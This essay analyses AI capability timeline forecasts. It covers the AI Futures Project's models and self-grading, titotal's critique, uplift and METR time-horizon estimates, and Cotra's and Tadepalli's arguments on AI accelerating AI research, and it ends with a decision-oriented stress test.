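In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025) objected that the curve had little justification and reached infinity on a fixed date. titotal also pointed out that a graph the group shared publicly did not come from the model. Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published, agreed with parts of it and promised changes.

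In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project continued to defend faster-than-exponential growth as plausible. On the starting point, Lifland replied that the parameters should change for a much weaker AI. If the best systems could only manage one-second tasks, Lifland would think rapid acceleration much less likely. The May revision had already made acceleration more likely as the horizon gets longer.

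That answer is reasonable, but it implies that the formula isn't a general law of how horizons grow. Lifland and Jurkovic chose its parameters by judgement for AI as of early 2025. The group also argued that publishing a flawed model lets others see its assumptions and improve on them, and titotal's critique is a good example.

A critic who prefers a constant doubling time has a similar problem. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the ten doublings before March 2025 took about 70 months. They would have taken 84 months on the accelerating curve and 45 months at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. The accelerating curve therefore fits the past somewhat better than the constant 4.5 months, which most people would consider the cautious choice, although a constant seven months fits better than either.

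### The revised model and its score

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model*, which put the median for full coding automation roughly three to five years later, mainly because it treated the automation of research more carefully. Its main milestone is the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

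Forecasts from the new model soon moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's new task set gave faster growth and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his four-month doubling time.

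By August the group had concluded that the time horizon was a poor basis for its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group added a method based on *uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that (uplift − 1) would double every five months. On these estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

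This method avoids the infinite curve but needs a reliable measure of uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. Both figures are probably biased, in opposite directions. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. If the true value in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029, a year later.

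The group also graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. With more data, it later raised this estimate to about 75%, and then to between 70% and 90%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

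The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous graph. Few forecasters publish predictions precise enough to be proved wrong in this way, and the group deserves credit for doing so and for reporting the unflattering number.

### One report moves the forecast to 2027

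The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

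All of the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030. Lifland's overall median had stayed around 2030 or a little later since April 2025, while estimates from the underlying models moved by years in both directions.

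Several simple extrapolations support the new dates, with results from July 2027 to mid-2028. They aren't independent, because most use Anthropic's data in some form. The group also ran its existing model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and got a median of February 2027. The date is later if the futures must also have a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth than most of them have.

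A lot depends on this one estimate, and Anthropic redacted the best evidence for it. METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.24 times. Mowshowitz reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, so the low end of METR's range would be in line with his forecast.

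### Cotra's argument from the same report

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. Cotra did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

The first step separates software from hardware. AI gets better because companies train with more compute and because better algorithms get more out of each unit of compute. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from software. If total progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must speed up by a factor x, where

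s × x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

x is 3 if software normally provides half of progress and 2.5 if it provides two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes both matter equally, so software progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). If the growth of experiment compute hasn't changed, labour must become 4 to 9 times as effective to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

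Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks the uplift needed by now, after several months at the higher speed, may be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The closeness of these figures is only weak evidence that either is right, because Cotra's could easily be 4 or 20 and the staff's is based on impressions.

Cotra's conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on a race between better AI researchers and harder problems. Suppose the next doubling of AI ability takes 12 months, every doubling makes research twice as fast, and every doubling needs f times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes f/2 times as long as the last:

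| Extra work per doubling (f) | Time for successive doublings (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 … | Infinite after 48 months |
| 1.8 | 12, 10.8, 9.7, 8.7 … | Infinite after 120 months |
| 2.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 2.2 | 12, 13.2, 14.5, 16.0 … | Gradual slowdown |

This makes the r in the April 2025 model better justified, because it comes from a mechanism. But an r of 0.9 corresponds to f = 1.8 and an r of 1.1 to f = 2.2, so forecasters would have to know how fast research gets harder more precisely than anyone does.

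### The case for slower growth

Cotra's second step assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than before. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts this, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

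For example, suppose software progress is three times as fast as before. If compute for experiments grew at its old rate, labour would have to be 7.4 times as effective. If the company scaled up compute and labour together, tripling each would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself caused less than half of the acceleration.

A better model can supply more research labour almost at once, but it can't supply chips. If progress needs both, growth in the supply of chips limits how far the acceleration can compound. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the speed-up, but that doesn't rule out this limit, because compute for experiments is a separate quantity.

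Slower growth in compute would also affect the underlying trend. Lengthening training runs can't add to this growth for much longer, so it could fall from fivefold a year to between 2.9- and 3.6-fold. If the time horizon grows in proportion to compute on a log scale, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to between 4.5 and 5.4 months. Assuming proportional growth is reasonable unless AI can improve algorithms without more compute, in which case it is pessimistic.

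The AI Futures Project already allows for some of this. Its April 2025 model assumed that compute would grow half as fast from 2029. In its February 2026 grading, the group estimated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Adjusting for slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers delayed this by about a year or less, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

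Some forecasters expect full automation much later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040, and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. This view doesn't require METR's trend to break, since a model might finish year-long software projects by 2030 and still be unable to do jobs that depend on judgment, physical work or other people's cooperation.

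A slowdown does not have to mean a long wait. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* also forecast slower growth, but its median forecast was still three years until artificial general intelligence.

### Mechanism and validation

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would let a forecaster use a function of time only if it follows from a mechanism and then agrees with new data. The AI Futures Project's models partly meet the first condition. They include AI's contribution to AI research, which is no longer in doubt, so they are better founded than a curve chosen for its fit. But while an engineer can measure how much rain runs off a hectare of tarmac, the difficulty of the next doubling in AI ability is a guess, as was the 10% in the original model.

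The record on the second condition is poor so far. Most of the predictions for 2025 tested the least important part of the model, because AI was contributing little to research at the time and an ordinary trend line would have faced nearly the same test. METR's November estimate was the first serious test of the research speed-up, the feature that distinguishes these models. If that estimate is right, the revised model gave the outcome less than a 4% chance, while the cruder 2025 scenario came within five months of it.

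Keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate is a sensible way to update, but the estimate then can't also be used to test the forecasts. The new forecasts can still be tested at the end of 2027. They will have failed if no company is close to having a superhuman AI researcher by then and nobody has deliberately slowed down.

### A stress test

When planners on the Colorado River couldn't agree on its future, they varied the conditions to find the point at which a plan failed. Forecasters can do the same with the time until an AI agent can handle a year of human work, or 2,000 hours.

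The starting value needs some care. Sixteen hours was the limit of METR's previous task set, and the newest figure, from Kinniment and colleagues, is about 40 hours, as Faisal reports. Both are 50% horizons. Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder was a year of work at 80% reliability, and the best models' 80% horizon is probably around four hours. This table gives the months needed from each starting value:

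| Doubling time | From 16 hours (7.0 doublings) | From 40 hours (5.6 doublings) | From 4 hours, at 80% reliability (9.0 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months each | 49 | 40 | 63 |
| 3.6 months, then each 10% longer | 34 | 26 | 49 |
| 3.6 months each | 25 | 20 | 32 |
| 3.6 months, then each 10% shorter | 19 | 16 | 22 |

The choice between the first two columns makes little difference, because the 16-hour reading dates from spring 2026. Counting 25 months from then gives roughly the same date, mid-2028, as counting 20 months from November. Errors in the human task times matter a little more. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate.

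The type of work matters most. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, such work is almost 16 months ahead of the table. It also estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's, which would put that work four to six months behind the table.

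Now take someone who has to finish a project before AI reaches this level, such as a hospital replacing software that an AI agent could break into. Assume that finishing late is useless. Using the 40-hour column, this is how many of the four growth assumptions leave enough time:

| Length of project | Start now | Wait a year for better data |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 24 months | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
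| 36 months | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In every row of the grid, a one-year project will be ready in time if the hospital starts now, but might be late if it waits. A project started now would be late only if the doubling time averaged less than 2.1 months, which is shorter than even the 2.5 months METR once found on a separate coding benchmark. The hospital can therefore make this decision without knowing whether Lifland or Erdil is right.

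A two-year project will finish in time only if doublings average at least 4.3 months, so here the disagreement matters. Suppose that finishing in time would prevent a loss of $100 million. The project is then worth up to $20 million to someone who gives doublings that slow a 20% chance, and up to $80 million to someone who gives them an 80% chance. The person who expects slower progress therefore has more reason to start. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher next year should spend the money on measures that take months, even if they protect less.

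Some commitments can avoid dates. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. According to Cotra, the company has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that it already has. Such a rule works in every row of the grid as long as someone measures progress quickly enough. METR began its investigation in August and published its report in November. In the fastest row, the sixth doubling takes about two months, so if a report took as long as METR's, the horizon would more than double before it was published.
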